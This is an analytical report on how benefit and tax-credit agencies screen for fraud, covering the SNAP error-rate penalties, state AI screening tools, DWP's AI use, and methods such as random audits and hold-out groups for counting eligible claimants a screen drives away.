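The Employee Retention Credit paid American employers that kept staff on during the pandemic. Firms could claim it long afterwards by amending old tax returns, and promoters encouraged many ineligible firms to do so. In September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new claims. It began processing some of them in mid-2024, but about 1.2 million were still waiting that October, many for over a year, according to the Daily Herald's *IRS must ramp up resources for identity-theft victims, says watchdog*.

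The IRS tried to sort the claims by risk. In June 2024 it announced that it had reviewed more than a million claims. It considered 10% to 20% of them so likely to be wrong that it planned to refuse them, and another 10% to 20% safe enough to pay. The remaining 60% to 70% showed warning signs that needed more analysis, so although the scoring may have been sensible, most firms were still waiting for a decision.

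The wait hurt honest firms whether or not the IRS suspected them. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, reported that some businesses had closed while they waited and others were paying interest on loans they had taken out. Owners could not look up the status of their claims, and the refusal letters were often too unclear to answer. A promoter who had filed hundreds of bad claims did not have to meet a payroll while waiting. Collins did not estimate how many honest firms had closed, or how many would have survived if the IRS had paid them promptly.

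The delays continued into 2025. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues MidYear Report to Congress*, Collins set an objective of finishing all remaining claims for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The IRS had meanwhile lost about a quarter of its workforce.

In July 2025, Congress cancelled the credit for some firms that were still waiting for it. The law, which also tightened SNAP's work requirement, stopped the IRS from paying any outstanding claim for the second half of 2021 that was filed after 31 January 2024. This saves a great deal of checking and probably blocks many false claims. But the filing date doesn't show whether a firm kept its staff on, so an honest employer that filed a day late and is still unpaid can no longer collect the credit, however good its records are.

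## What agencies count and what they are rewarded for

HMRC can show that error and fraud in research relief fell sharply, but not how many valid claims were also lost. Most agencies have a similar gap in their figures. Auditors can find wrong payments in an agency's records and add them to its official error rate, but an eligible person who gives up usually leaves no record, and the money she would have received shows up as lower spending. Officials can therefore meet their targets partly by losing honest claimants, even if no official wants this to happen.

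### How the food-aid error rate works

In American food assistance (SNAP), a great deal of money now depends on a single error rate. Each state checks a random sample of the households on SNAP and works out what each should have received. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks some of these cases. The payment error rate is then

(overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits paid.

USDA (2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, split this into overpayments (9.28%) and underpayments (1.33%). They work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the recent cuts to SNAP.

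The SNAP payment error rate leaves out small mistakes, which in 2025 meant errors of up to $57. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) point out in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that it also leaves out every eligible household that a state wrongly turned away. If a family is entitled to $300 a month, paying it $400 or $200 counts as a $100 error, but wrongly refusing it counts as no error. If the state approves an eligible family but misses a procedural step, the family's whole benefit can count as an error. A caseworker who is unsure about a case therefore protects the state's rate by refusing it.

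The rate does not measure fraud, as USDA (2025) acknowledged when it released the previous year's figures. The Trump administration has nevertheless described the errors as fraud, waste and abuse, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026). Bergh and Rosenbaum report that state agencies were at fault for more than half of the overpaid dollars in 2023. Households usually have to repay overpayments even when the mistake wasn't theirs.

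### Making states pay for their errors

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. The July 2025 law that tightened the work requirement also makes states with high error rates pay a share, starting in October 2027. The table uses the 2025 error rates and Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimates of the annual cost.

| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States in this range | Example |
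| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 | Nebraska (5.90%): nothing |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 | Nevada (6.22%): $50 million |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 | Michigan (9.89%): $300 million |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 | California (10.93%): $1.9 billion |
| 13.33% or more | 15%, after a delay | 6 | Georgia (15.21%): nothing in the first year |

Small changes in the rate can be worth a lot of money. California would save about $600 million a year by getting its rate just below 10%. States with the highest rates are allowed to delay paying. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may now owe about $100 million, which it could have put off if its rate had stayed high.

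A state can also lower its rate without correcting a single mistake. Imagine a state that pays $100 million a month in benefits and makes $10 million of errors. Its rate is 10%, so it owes $15 million. Households with irregular wages receive $20 million of the benefits, and $6 million of the errors are in their cases. All of them are eligible, but the state often gets the amount wrong. It starts demanding more payslips, and half of these households give up. The state now pays $90 million with $7 million of errors, a rate of 7.8%, and owes only $4.5 million. (The example ignores the delay between measuring the rate and charging the state.)

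Some states seem to be making SNAP harder to get. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Arizona apparently refused applicants who could not document who lived in their home, even when staff had no reason to doubt them. The number of Arizonans on SNAP fell by more than half in the ten months after the law passed. The state had also laid off hundreds of eligibility workers, so backlogs probably explain part of the fall. Arizona has since dropped the documentation rule. Illinois and Georgia now make most households recertify twice as often. In Indiana, the programmes that lost the most people were those that asked for proof most often.

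SNAP has lost more than 4.5 million participants nationwide. That total does not measure the effect of the new penalties, because the law also made many people ineligible. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, points out that the 2025 error rates mostly describe the programme before the law. They therefore cannot show how states responded.

Making states pay is sensible because it gives them more reason to spend their own money on preventing overpayments, and because state agencies cause many of the errors. But the same law cut the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, starting in October 2026. This leaves states with less money for trained staff just as mistakes become more expensive.

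The penalties also depend heavily on luck. Bauer and Schanzenbach found that the 95% confidence interval around a typical state's error rate is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the middle brackets. Comparing two years is even less reliable because both rates are uncertain, and a change of less than about three points could easily be chance. A state whose rate falls by one point after it buys new software will not know whether the software worked.

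### The measure that carries no penalty

One federal measure, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, does count wrongful denials. Reviewers examine cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended SNAP benefits. In 2024 they found at least one fault in 43.81% of these cases, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). The rate ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, one of the two states that now require more frequent recertification.

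USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports an overall error rate of 44.5% for 2023, nearly double the 2016 rate. The overall rate also counts faults such as late or unclear letters, and the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that states face no comparable penalty for these wrong decisions.

Even the 17% leaves out many of the honest people a programme loses. The measure covers only agency decisions, so it misses people who never applied. If a state follows the rules when it closes a case over a missing payslip, reviewers will presumably call the decision accurate, even if the household was eligible.

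### The tools that states are buying

Several states have bought AI tools to find errors before the penalties begin. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek article by Blake based largely on reporting by Proof News, describes the systems in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia. Officials in all three states say staff still make the decisions.

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. In three months it completed 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. Michigan spends roughly $3 billion a year on SNAP benefits. Even if each error would have recurred every month for a year, catching errors at this pace would lower the state's payment error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The rate would have to fall by nearly two points to reach the next bracket down. But a small improvement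 could still be valuable, because Michigan is only 0.11 points below the level at which it would owe about $150 million more. The state is spending a total of $37.5 million to reduce its error rate, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026).

Nevada paid about $1 million for a system from the software company SAS that scores possible errors across the caseload by risk. SAS reported that the system helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. That is about 0.16% of Nevada's benefits, and the state needs to cut its error rate by slightly more than 0.2 percentage points to avoid a bill of about $50 million. The purchase therefore looks worthwhile for the state's budget. West Virginia, which could owe $30 million, spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027.

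Officials and a vendor reported these results, which contain little information about honest claimants. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. Nevada says its system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, but it can only know this if it follows up with the flagged households that dropped out. A caseworker who has the final say may still respond to a flag by asking for more payslips, and the error rate gives her a strong reason to do so.

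Checks like these can also help honest households. Catching an overpayment before it goes out spares a family from repaying it later, and finding an underpayment gets the family more money. It would be useful to know how much of Michigan's $150,000 in errors was underpayments.

### What vendors promise

The new penalties help vendors sell screening software. SAS says its product has gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have", and one of its principal solutions architects spent three months visiting dozens of states to discuss the product and their budgets. States also have few alternatives, because new eligibility workers often need a year or more of training. A vendor can show a state how many dollars of errors its software found. Because the claimant bears the loss from a wrongful flag, that loss need not appear in the vendor's results or the state's payment error rate.

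In *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on fraud-detection algorithms, Gilman (2026) argues that vendors make large profits by promising efficiency and savings that they don't deliver. Governments often don't understand the systems they buy, and vendors claim that the details are trade secrets, so a claimant may be unable to find out why a system flagged her for fraud. Gilman adds that constitutional rights to a fair process apply only to government decisions, although private companies now effectively run some anti-fraud programmes.

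Michigan's MiDAS illustrates these problems well, although Gilman applies its 93% error rate too widely. The argument also fits systems that accuse people of fraud better than it fits MiCARA, which looks for mistakes before the state pays. Secrecy is a problem for both kinds of system, since outsiders can't check a wrongful-flag rate that a state or its vendor won't publish.

### Britain's savings target

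Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030-31. It also aims to cut overpayments from 3.2% of benefit spending to 2.8% by 2028-29, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of the department's letter to Parliament. The Universal Credit advances model has contributed very little so far, and DWP is relying much more on case reviews and up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff.

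DWP reports that officials underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion in 2025-26. It also reports £3.7 billion of "unfulfilled eligibility", money that existing claimants could have received if they had reported their circumstances correctly. Together these are about half of the £9.9 billion that DWP overpaid. Neither figure includes eligible people who do not claim. Paying claimants what they missed would raise spending, so it would not help meet a savings target.

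Pension Credit has low take-up and a high overpayment rate, and DWP is introducing reviews of existing claims. If a review frightens an eligible pensioner into closing her claim, spending falls just as it does when a review stops an overpayment.

Parliament has pushed for even fewer overpayments. In May 2026 the chair of its Public Accounts Committee asked whether 2.8% was really the lowest achievable overpayment rate, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The chair also asked what DWP would do about official error, and reducing such error could help claimants too.

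### What DWP said about AI

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what share of the referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. DWP gave none of these figures in its answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It said that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation".

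Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions.

These two statements do not contradict each other if read literally. A case review checks whether a claim is correct, and many incorrect claims are honest mistakes. If the model picks a claim for review and an official later suspects fraud, the official makes the referral. The word "directly" allows for this. The test might also have started after DWP gave its answer.

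Still, the answer was unhelpful and could easily mislead. The advances model had been sending high-risk requests to staff for years. DWP had already published an analysis of how the model's referrals differed between groups, and in July 2026 it sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness. DWP could have given Spencer the relevant figures and explained why it did not count those referrals as fraud investigations. The distinction means little to a claimant, who may have to hand over her bank statements in a review whether or not anyone suspects her of fraud.

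### The case for strict screening

Some fraud against public programmes is very large. Gilman, a critic of fraud algorithms, cites a federal estimate that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion from unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. In Minnesota, federal prosecutors uncovered a scheme centred on the non-profit Feeding Our Future that took about $250 million from a child nutrition programme by billing for meals that children never received. An agency that ignored such losses would fail the children the money was meant to feed, as well as taxpayers.

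But the thieves in that scheme ran organisations that claimed to provide meals, so asking poor families for more payslips would not have stopped them. Comparing the number of meals billed with the number of children nearby might have, without requiring more paperwork from the families.

Terryberry (2025), in *Food Stamp Program Integrity Measures Will Lower Costs for States*, argues that even the reported SNAP error rates are too low. Terryberry works for the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group that favours stricter checks. The rates exclude small errors, which gives this argument some support. They also omit wrongful denials, which suggests that they understate the harm to eligible people as well.

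The best argument for wider data matching is that governments often already have the information they need, as California did when it paid claims in prisoners' names. In Britain, a 2025 law lets DWP get information from banks to find overpayments earlier, which is estimated to save £2.1 billion by 2030-31. Matching could also spare honest claimants from sending documents, or find people who are missing out on support, but an agency whose only target is savings has little reason to use it in these ways.

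### What the law requires

US law mainly protects people after an agency has made a decision. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court ruling, the government must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare. SNAP rules require clear and timely notices. Gilman argues that individual hearings cannot fix a fault that affects thousands of people, and that American anti-discrimination law generally covers only intentional bias. Under White House guidance from April 2025, federal agencies must assess "high-impact" AI systems, but the states run the SNAP tools.

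In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect protected groups, and data protection law requires an assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. Under government policy, central departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools. None of these rules specifically requires the Department for Work and Pensions to count the eligible people who give up on claiming.

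The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Before using such a system, a public body must assess who could be harmed and how, and what it will do if that happens. It must also register its use of the system and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so agencies should check the date in the Act as amended.

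The Act's entry on benefits covers individuals, so it would not apply to fraud screening of business subsidies. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. MiDAS and Robodebt both relied on simple averaging rules, so systems like them would probably fall outside the Act despite the harm those two did.

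## How to measure the honest claimants a screen drives away

To count the honest claimants a screen drives away, an agency has to know who was eligible and who would have received support without the screen. Its normal records show neither. A file may show that a woman's benefit ended in March after a request for payslips, but not whether she still qualified or would have left anyway. The methods below work for any kind of screen, including machine-learning models. The best examples of their use concern paperwork rules, so the numbers from those examples apply much less well to other kinds of screen.

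### What investigations leave out

An agency usually learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which arises when past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). Medicine has long had a similar problem called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill, the results are a poor guide to how well a quicker test works on everyone else.

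Benefit agencies rarely investigate claims that the screen cleared, so they don't know how much fraud it misses. They close many flagged claims because nobody replied, so they never find out who was claiming. People who were too afraid to apply have no claim to investigate. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a milder version of this problem, in which nobody learns the truth about cases that a system treats as fraud, but the truth about cases it lets through eventually emerges. That last assumption is too optimistic for many benefits, because an agency may never discover an unreported job.

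Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), an agency cannot determine a model's average error, or some of the differences in its errors between groups, from selectively observed outcomes without further assumptions. One common assumption is that claims which look alike in the records are alike, whether or not staff investigated them. This is wrong if a caseworker chose one of them because the claimant sounded evasive on the telephone. The methods in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also need every kind of claim to have some chance of being observed. An agency that never investigates pensioners cannot learn their error rate from its checks on younger people. Randomly choosing which claims to investigate solves both problems,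 as long as the agency can find out the truth about those claims.

### Checking a sample of closed cases

It is simplest to start with people who have already lost their support. Suppose an agency has closed 40,000 cases since it introduced a screen. It picks 500 at random and asks staff who did not work on them to check whether each person qualified on the day the case closed. If 175 people, or 35%, did, the agency can estimate that 0.35 × 40,000 = 14,000 eligible people lost their support.

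Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. The standard error of the 35% is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 500) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 30.8% to 39.2%, or about 12,300 to 15,700 people. This is precise enough for most decisions and requires only 500 checks.

The interval accounts only for chance in sampling. Suppose staff can trace 300 of the 500 people, and 105 of those (again 35%) were eligible. If none of the missing 200 were eligible, the true share in the sample is 21%. If all of them were, it is 61%. The estimate could then be anywhere from 8,400 to 24,400 before allowing for chance. Money is usually better spent on finding the missing people than on drawing a larger sample.

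Even a perfect sample of closed cases omits people who never applied. If news of the screen had stopped another 10,000 eligible people from claiming, the estimate would still be 14,000, because none of them had a case to close. The 14,000 also includes some people who would have lost their support even without the screen, perhaps by not submitting a form that the agency had always required. The estimate measures how many eligible people lost support, which may be more or less than the number the screen drove away.

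Burghardt, Silva and Hulsey (2004) made this kind of check in *Case Study of National School Lunch Program Verification Outcomes*, which covered 21 large metropolitan school districts in the United States. The program offers free or reduced-price meals to children from low-income families. Parents state their income on a form, and districts later ask a small sample of approved families to prove it. This process involved no risk score or machine learning.

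Half of the selected families did not reply by the deadline in December 2002, so the districts had to end their benefits. Only 8% lost their benefits because of what their documents showed. Interviewers then visited 632 of the families that had not replied, and just over half were eligible for at least the benefit they had lost. About a quarter of the families that had not replied were receiving free or reduced-price meals again by 1 March.

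The researchers also interviewed 532 families that had passed the check with no change. About a third were not eligible for their benefit two to three months later. After allowing for changes in income since the check, the researchers estimated that roughly a fifth had been ineligible when they passed. A reply was therefore a poor test of eligibility, and an agency that re-examined only its closed cases would have missed this.

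These shares don't describe the whole country. Officials recruited the districts instead of drawing them at random, and nearly half had aimed their checks at families more likely to be ineligible. Some of the families that didn't respond may also have gained or lost eligibility between the deadline and the interview.

### Finding out what the screen caused

To find out how many people a screen drove away, an agency needs to compare people who faced it with similar people who did not. The most reliable way is to introduce the screen first in randomly chosen areas, then compare everyone there with everyone elsewhere, including people who never applied. Jharkhand introduced its fingerprint readers this way, which is why the evidence on them is so good. The method misses any fear that news coverage spreads nationwide. It also needs a fair number of areas, because even a million claimants in four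 areas provide only four places to compare, and one factory closure could distort the result.

Most agencies already introduce new systems in stages, but they choose the order for practical reasons. Researchers can compare trends in areas that get the screen early and late, as they did in Indiana. The comparison may mislead if the agency starts with the areas where it suspects the most fraud, or where its offices work best. Drawing the order by lot costs almost nothing and removes most of that doubt. The comparison ends once every area has the screen, so researchers can't use a three-month rollout to measure effects after two years.

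Where a system produces a risk score, an agency can compare claims just above and just below the threshold for flagging. If it flags every claim that scores 70 or more, claims that score 69 and 71 should be nearly identical apart from the flag. If the share of people still receiving support six months later drops suddenly at 70, the flag is probably the cause. An agency can often make this comparison with records it already has. But the result applies only to claims near the threshold, and the flag may affect someone who scores 95 very differently. The comparison also fails if claimants can adjust their claims to stay below the threshold, as American firms did when they bunched at $150,000, or if another rule takes effect at the same score.

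### Sparing some claims at random

A hold-out group is a random set of claims that an agency exempts from the screen or its consequences. Ideally, the agency scores all claims but treats the flagged ones in the hold-out group as if they had passed. It can then compare flagged claims that faced the consequences with flagged claims that did not.

In another invented example, a screen flags 20,000 claims. The agency handles 18,000 of them as usual and lets a random 2,000 go through. Six months later, it checks the eligibility of 500 people from each group.

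| Per 100 flagged claims, six months later | Hold-out group | Screened group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible and receiving support | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Not eligible but receiving support | 25 | 10 | −15 |
| Not receiving support | 15 | 38 | +23 |

An agency without a hold-out group would see only that 38 of every 100 flagged claims had ended, and might count all 38 as fraud prevented. The comparison shows that 15 would have ended without the screen. The screen ended the other 23, of which 15 were from ineligible people, not all of them dishonest, and eight were from eligible people, who lost their support. Across the 18,000 screened claims, the screen ended about 2,700 ineligible claims and 1,440 eligible ones.

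With 500 eligibility checks in each group, the 95% interval around the figure of eight runs from about two to 14. An agency needs many more checks to tell whether a small loss has become smaller.

Using a hold-out group means the agency knowingly pays some false claims. It can limit the cost by keeping the group small and leaving out claims with strong evidence against them, such as those in the name of someone who has died, and it can reclaim the money later. More seriously, a hold-out group measures what happens after a flag but not the fear of getting one. People do not know which group they are in, so someone who is too frightened to apply is missing from both.

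### Auditing at random and estimating take-up

Random audits show how accurate a screen is. The agency randomly selects some claims the screen flagged and some it cleared, then investigates them all equally thoroughly. The flagged sample gives the screen's precision, and the cleared sample gives the fraud it missed. If the agency weights each sample by the number of claims it represents, the samples together also give the false positive rate and the share of all claims that are false, which DWP does not have for Universal Credit advances.

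Measuring missed fraud takes a large audit when that fraud is rare. In the earlier example of a million claims, the screen at its middle threshold cleared 935,000 claims, of which 4,000 were false. An audit of 1,500 cleared claims would find about six false ones, and could easily find three or ten. An audit of only 500 flagged claims would estimate the screen's 25% precision to within about four percentage points.

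Random audits do not show how many people give up because of the screen. They can also drive people away, since an honest person may find a random check as alarming as a targeted one. To reduce this risk, the agency should keep paying people during the audit and check its own records before asking for documents. It should also report unanswered audits separately, because counting them as fraud could again mistake honest people who gave up for fraudsters, the error the audits were meant to correct.

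To count people who never applied, an agency has to start from the whole population instead of its list of claims. It can apply the programme's rules to tax and household records to estimate who qualifies, then link the results to its payment records to see who receives support. A survey can add facts the records lack, such as who lives in the home. The records can misclassify people with irregular wages, who may qualify in one month and not the next, and the survey may miss people who avoid the government.

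Changes in the rules or the economy can also reduce take-up, so an estimate of the screen's effect is much more useful if the agency can compare take-up in areas with and without the screen.

### The school-meals pilots

An American study from the early 2000s combined a comparison of this kind with an independent check of eligibility. USDA was worried that too many ineligible children were receiving free or reduced-price school meals, so it let some districts try stricter paperwork rules, which involved no automated screening. Burghardt, Gleason and colleagues (2004) measured the effects in *Evaluation of the National School Lunch Program Application/Verification Pilot Projects*.

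Nine of the districts in the study required every family to send proof of income, or of receiving public assistance, with the application. Another three let families apply without proof but checked more of them afterwards. Each of these three districts first checked a small sample. If at least a quarter of those families had their benefits cut or ended, the district checked half of the remaining applications, and if the same happened again, it checked all the rest.

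The researchers matched the 12 pilot districts with 12 similar ones that kept the normal procedures. In the third year of the pilots, they interviewed about 3,000 households and worked out from their incomes which children qualified. About 1,700 of these households had not been approved for cheaper meals, so the researchers could count eligible families who had given up or never applied.

The table shows the share of children approved for free or reduced-price meals, adjusted for differences between households. It leaves out children whom districts approved automatically because their families received other benefits.

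| What the child qualified for | Proof with application | Matched districts | More checks afterwards | Matched districts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free meals | 53% | 62% | 64% | 80% |
| Free or reduced-price meals | 42% | 51% | 62% | 71% |
| Neither | 3.9% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Requiring proof with the application cut approvals among eligible children by nine percentage points and did not measurably reduce approvals among ineligible ones. The extra checks cut approvals by 16 points among children who qualified for free meals. They may have kept out some ineligible children, but the fall from 8.6% to 6.1% could easily be due to chance, as could the nine-point fall in that pilot's second row. Neither procedure detectably changed the share of approved children who were eligible.

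USDA could not have learned this from its own figures. It found in its first-year analysis that fewer children were approved after the pilots began, but it could not tell whether the children no longer being approved were eligible. An official who assumed they were ineligible would have called the pilots a success.

The study is better at showing harm to eligible families than at ruling out a benefit. So few ineligible children were approved that the sample had only an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%, and a smaller deterrent effect could have gone unnoticed. The districts had also volunteered, and the researchers matched them instead of assigning the procedures at random. None of the nine districts that demanded proof up front was very large or in a central city. *Tightening Income Documentation in a Means-Tested Program* (Gleason, Burghardt and colleagues, 2008), a later journal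 article on up-front proof, reached the same conclusion.

### The IRS tries it with random groups

The IRS soon used the same approach with a stronger design to test what would happen if people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit had to prove that their children lived with them. Its computers first compared claims with birth, child-support and other records to find claimants whose children's residence it could not confirm. This data match followed by a demand for documents is close to how many current screens work.

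From those claimants, the IRS randomly chose 25,000 who had to send proof for tax year 2003 and a similar number who did not. According to the IRS (2005), 67% of the first group claimed the credit with children, compared with 74% of the second. The first group claimed $4.3 million less in total. Using a survey of both groups, the IRS estimated that $2.9 million to $3.3 million of this would have been claimed wrongly and that $1.1 million to $1.4 million, between a quarter and a third, would have gone to eligible people.

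The IRS repeated the test over the next two years, once in a single community and once with a revised method of choosing whom to ask for proof. The table, from the IRS's final report (2008), gives the results as shares of everyone asked.

| Test | Eligible, but put off claiming | Ineligible and put off claiming | Eligible and still claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2003, original method | 2–2.5% | 4.5–5% | 44% |
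| 2004, original method | 0.5–3% | 8–10.5% | 45% |
| 2004, one community | 3–4% | 12–13% | 44% |
| 2005, original method | 0.5–3% | 8–10.5% | 42% |
| 2005, revised method | 0–3% | 13–16% | 26% |

The revised method was better at selecting ineligible people, and it spared many eligible people the paperwork. But it selected only about 600,000 claimants nationally, compared with about 4 million under the original method. The IRS estimated that the revised method would reach only about a tenth of the people who wrongly claimed a child.

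The randomly chosen control groups were essential to these results. In 2003, 33 percent of the people asked for proof did not claim the credit with children. Without a control group, the IRS might have attributed all 33 percentage points to the new requirement, when 26 of them were ordinary turnover.

The table probably understates the harm to eligible people. The IRS presumed that anyone who claimed but could not prove where the child lived was ineligible. If a mother qualified but could not get a letter from the school, her claim would count as a wrong claim prevented. In the school-meals study, by contrast, interviewers worked out eligibility whether or not the family had sent papers. An agency that repeats the IRS test should use interviews to check the eligibility of a random sample of the people it refuses.

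### How claimed savings go wrong

Agencies often count every closed case as fraud prevented. Australia came close to doing this around 2010, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Social Development's *Benefit fraud initiatives* (2019), a review completed in 2012. When a data match led to a payment ending, Australia's savings figure included money the person would have been eligible for if she had complied with the agency's demands. New Zealand counted only the overpaid part. Australia also assumed that the overpayment would have continued for another 52 weeks, while New Zealand assumed 26.

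These choices can affect the calculated saving more than the screen does. Suppose a woman is entitled to $300 a week but receives $350, and her payments stop because she misses a deadline. New Zealand's method counts the $50 overpayment for 26 weeks, which gives a saving of $1,300. Australia's counts the full $350 for 52 weeks, which gives $18,200, or 14 times as much, and most of that is money she was entitled to.

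Assuming a fixed period also ignores people who come back. If this woman reapplies after a month and receives the correct $300, the agency has withheld about $1,200 that she was due and corrected an overpayment of $50 a week, rather than saving a year of her benefit. The agency can use payment records to count how many people return within three, six and 12 months. It should still count them as harmed, because they lost money in the meantime.

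An agency can also stop measuring too early. In the IRS tests, the deterrent effect faded after the first year, so multiplying the first year's savings by five would greatly exaggerate the five-year total. The harm can change too, because some eligible people learn to get through the check while others give up at their second or third recertification.

Some savings create costs elsewhere. Under the revised IRS method, the share of children claimed by the same taxpayer as before was 13 percentage points lower in the test group than in the control group. But the share claimed by someone else was seven points higher, so about half of the difference came from children being claimed on another tax return. If the new claimant was the right one, the change was an improvement, but it did not save the government the whole credit. Grandview, Missouri, withdrew from the school-meals pilots after two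 years because having fewer approved children reduced its state funding. A family that loses food assistance may turn to a food bank or an emergency housing service, whose costs do not appear in the benefit agency's accounts.

Averages can hide which people left. In the school districts that made extra checks, approvals fell by nine percentage points among all eligible children but by 16 points among those poor enough for free meals. An agency that published only the overall figure would have missed that the loss was greatest among these poorer children.

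The number of frauds detected does not show whether fraud is falling. The New Zealand review points out that better detection tends to raise the estimated level of fraud, because agencies base the estimate on the fraud they have found. Repeated random audits avoid this problem if their method stays the same.

### What to record before and after launch

An agency should decide what to measure before it turns the screen on, because it can't go back later to survey people as they were before. The IRS tests were unusually careful, yet GAO's *Earned Income Credit* (2003) found their evaluation plan incomplete a few months before the first letters went out. HMRC prepared less for its Child Benefit checks, and the National Audit Office found that it had failed to "adequately consider" the effect on families, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately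 consider’ impact* (2026).

The measures below would cover most programmes. The agency should break each measure down by income, disability, language and area or, for firms, by size. Someone outside the team that runs the screen should draw the samples and judge eligibility, because that team has an interest in the result.

| Measure | Data source | When to record it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications started, finished and abandoned | Application system | Monthly, from a year before launch |
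| Take-up among eligible people or firms | Linked tax and payment records, or a survey | Before launch, then yearly |
| Share of claims that are false, flagged and unflagged | Random audits | Before launch for all claims, then every six months |
| How flagged claims ended, with unanswered requests listed separately | Case records | Monthly after launch |
| Days without money for people later cleared | Payment records | Monthly after launch |
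| Share of closed cases that were eligible | Independent checks of a random sample | Before launch, then every six months |
| Eligible and ineligible claims lost because of the screen | Hold-out group, with eligibility checks | After 6, 12 and 24 months |
| People who return, or move to other support | Payment records linked across programmes | 3, 6, 12 and 24 months after each closure |

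## How to weigh honest claimants lost against fraud stopped

Once an agency has estimated how many false claims a screen stops and how many honest claimants it drives away, it still has to decide whether the exchange is a good one. Call the false claims stopped *F* and the honest claimants lost *H*. If paying one false claim does harm *vF* and losing one honest claimant does harm *vH*, then, ignoring running costs, the screen is worth having if

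*F*/*H* > *vH*/*vF*.

The left side describes what the screen does, and an agency can estimate it with audits and hold-out groups. The right side is a judgement about how bad one error is compared with the other. Every agency that runs a screen makes this judgement, even if nobody writes it down. If a screen loses two honest claimants for each false claim it stops, keeping it makes sense only if an exclusion does less than half as much harm as a false payment. The same rule applies to a data match, a fingerprint reader and a machine-learning model.

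### Finishing the million-claim example

At its middle threshold, the invented screen caught 16,000 false claims and wrongly flagged 49,000 honest ones. Most people who are flagged can still claim, so not all 49,000 are lost. If 20% of them give up, the programme loses 9,800 people. If 1% of the other 931,000 honest claimants hear about the screen and are too frightened to claim, it loses another 9,310, bringing the total, *H*, to 19,110. If staff refuse all 16,000 false claims, *F*/*H* is 0.84, so the programme loses about six honest claimants for every five false claims it stops.

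Nearly half of those six are people the screen would never have flagged. An agency that followed up only its flagged cases would miss them and calculate a ratio of 1.63, which looks much better.

The 1% is also the number an agency is least likely to know. If the true share is 0.5%, the ratio rises to 1.11, and if it is 2%, the ratio falls to 0.56. *F* may be too low as well, because some fraudsters will hear about the screen and not apply. If the screen deters 4,000 of them, the ratio rises from 0.84 to 1.05.

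### Putting a value on each error

The weights are easiest to work out per pound of benefit. Let *w* be the value of a pound to an honest recipient, compared with a pound in the hands of an average taxpayer. Let *k* be the cost of raising a pound of public money, which is usually more than a pound because taxes discourage some work and investment. Let *f* be whatever value society places on the false claimant's gain. Paying an honest claimant produces *w* and costs *k*, while paying a false claimant produces *f* and costs *k*, so

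*vH* = *w* − *k* and *vF* = *k* − *f*.

With *k* = 1.2 and *f* = 0.2, *vF* is 1. If *w* is 2, *vH* is 0.8, just below 0.84, so the screen narrowly passes. If *w* is 2.5, *vH* is 1.3 and the screen clearly fails.

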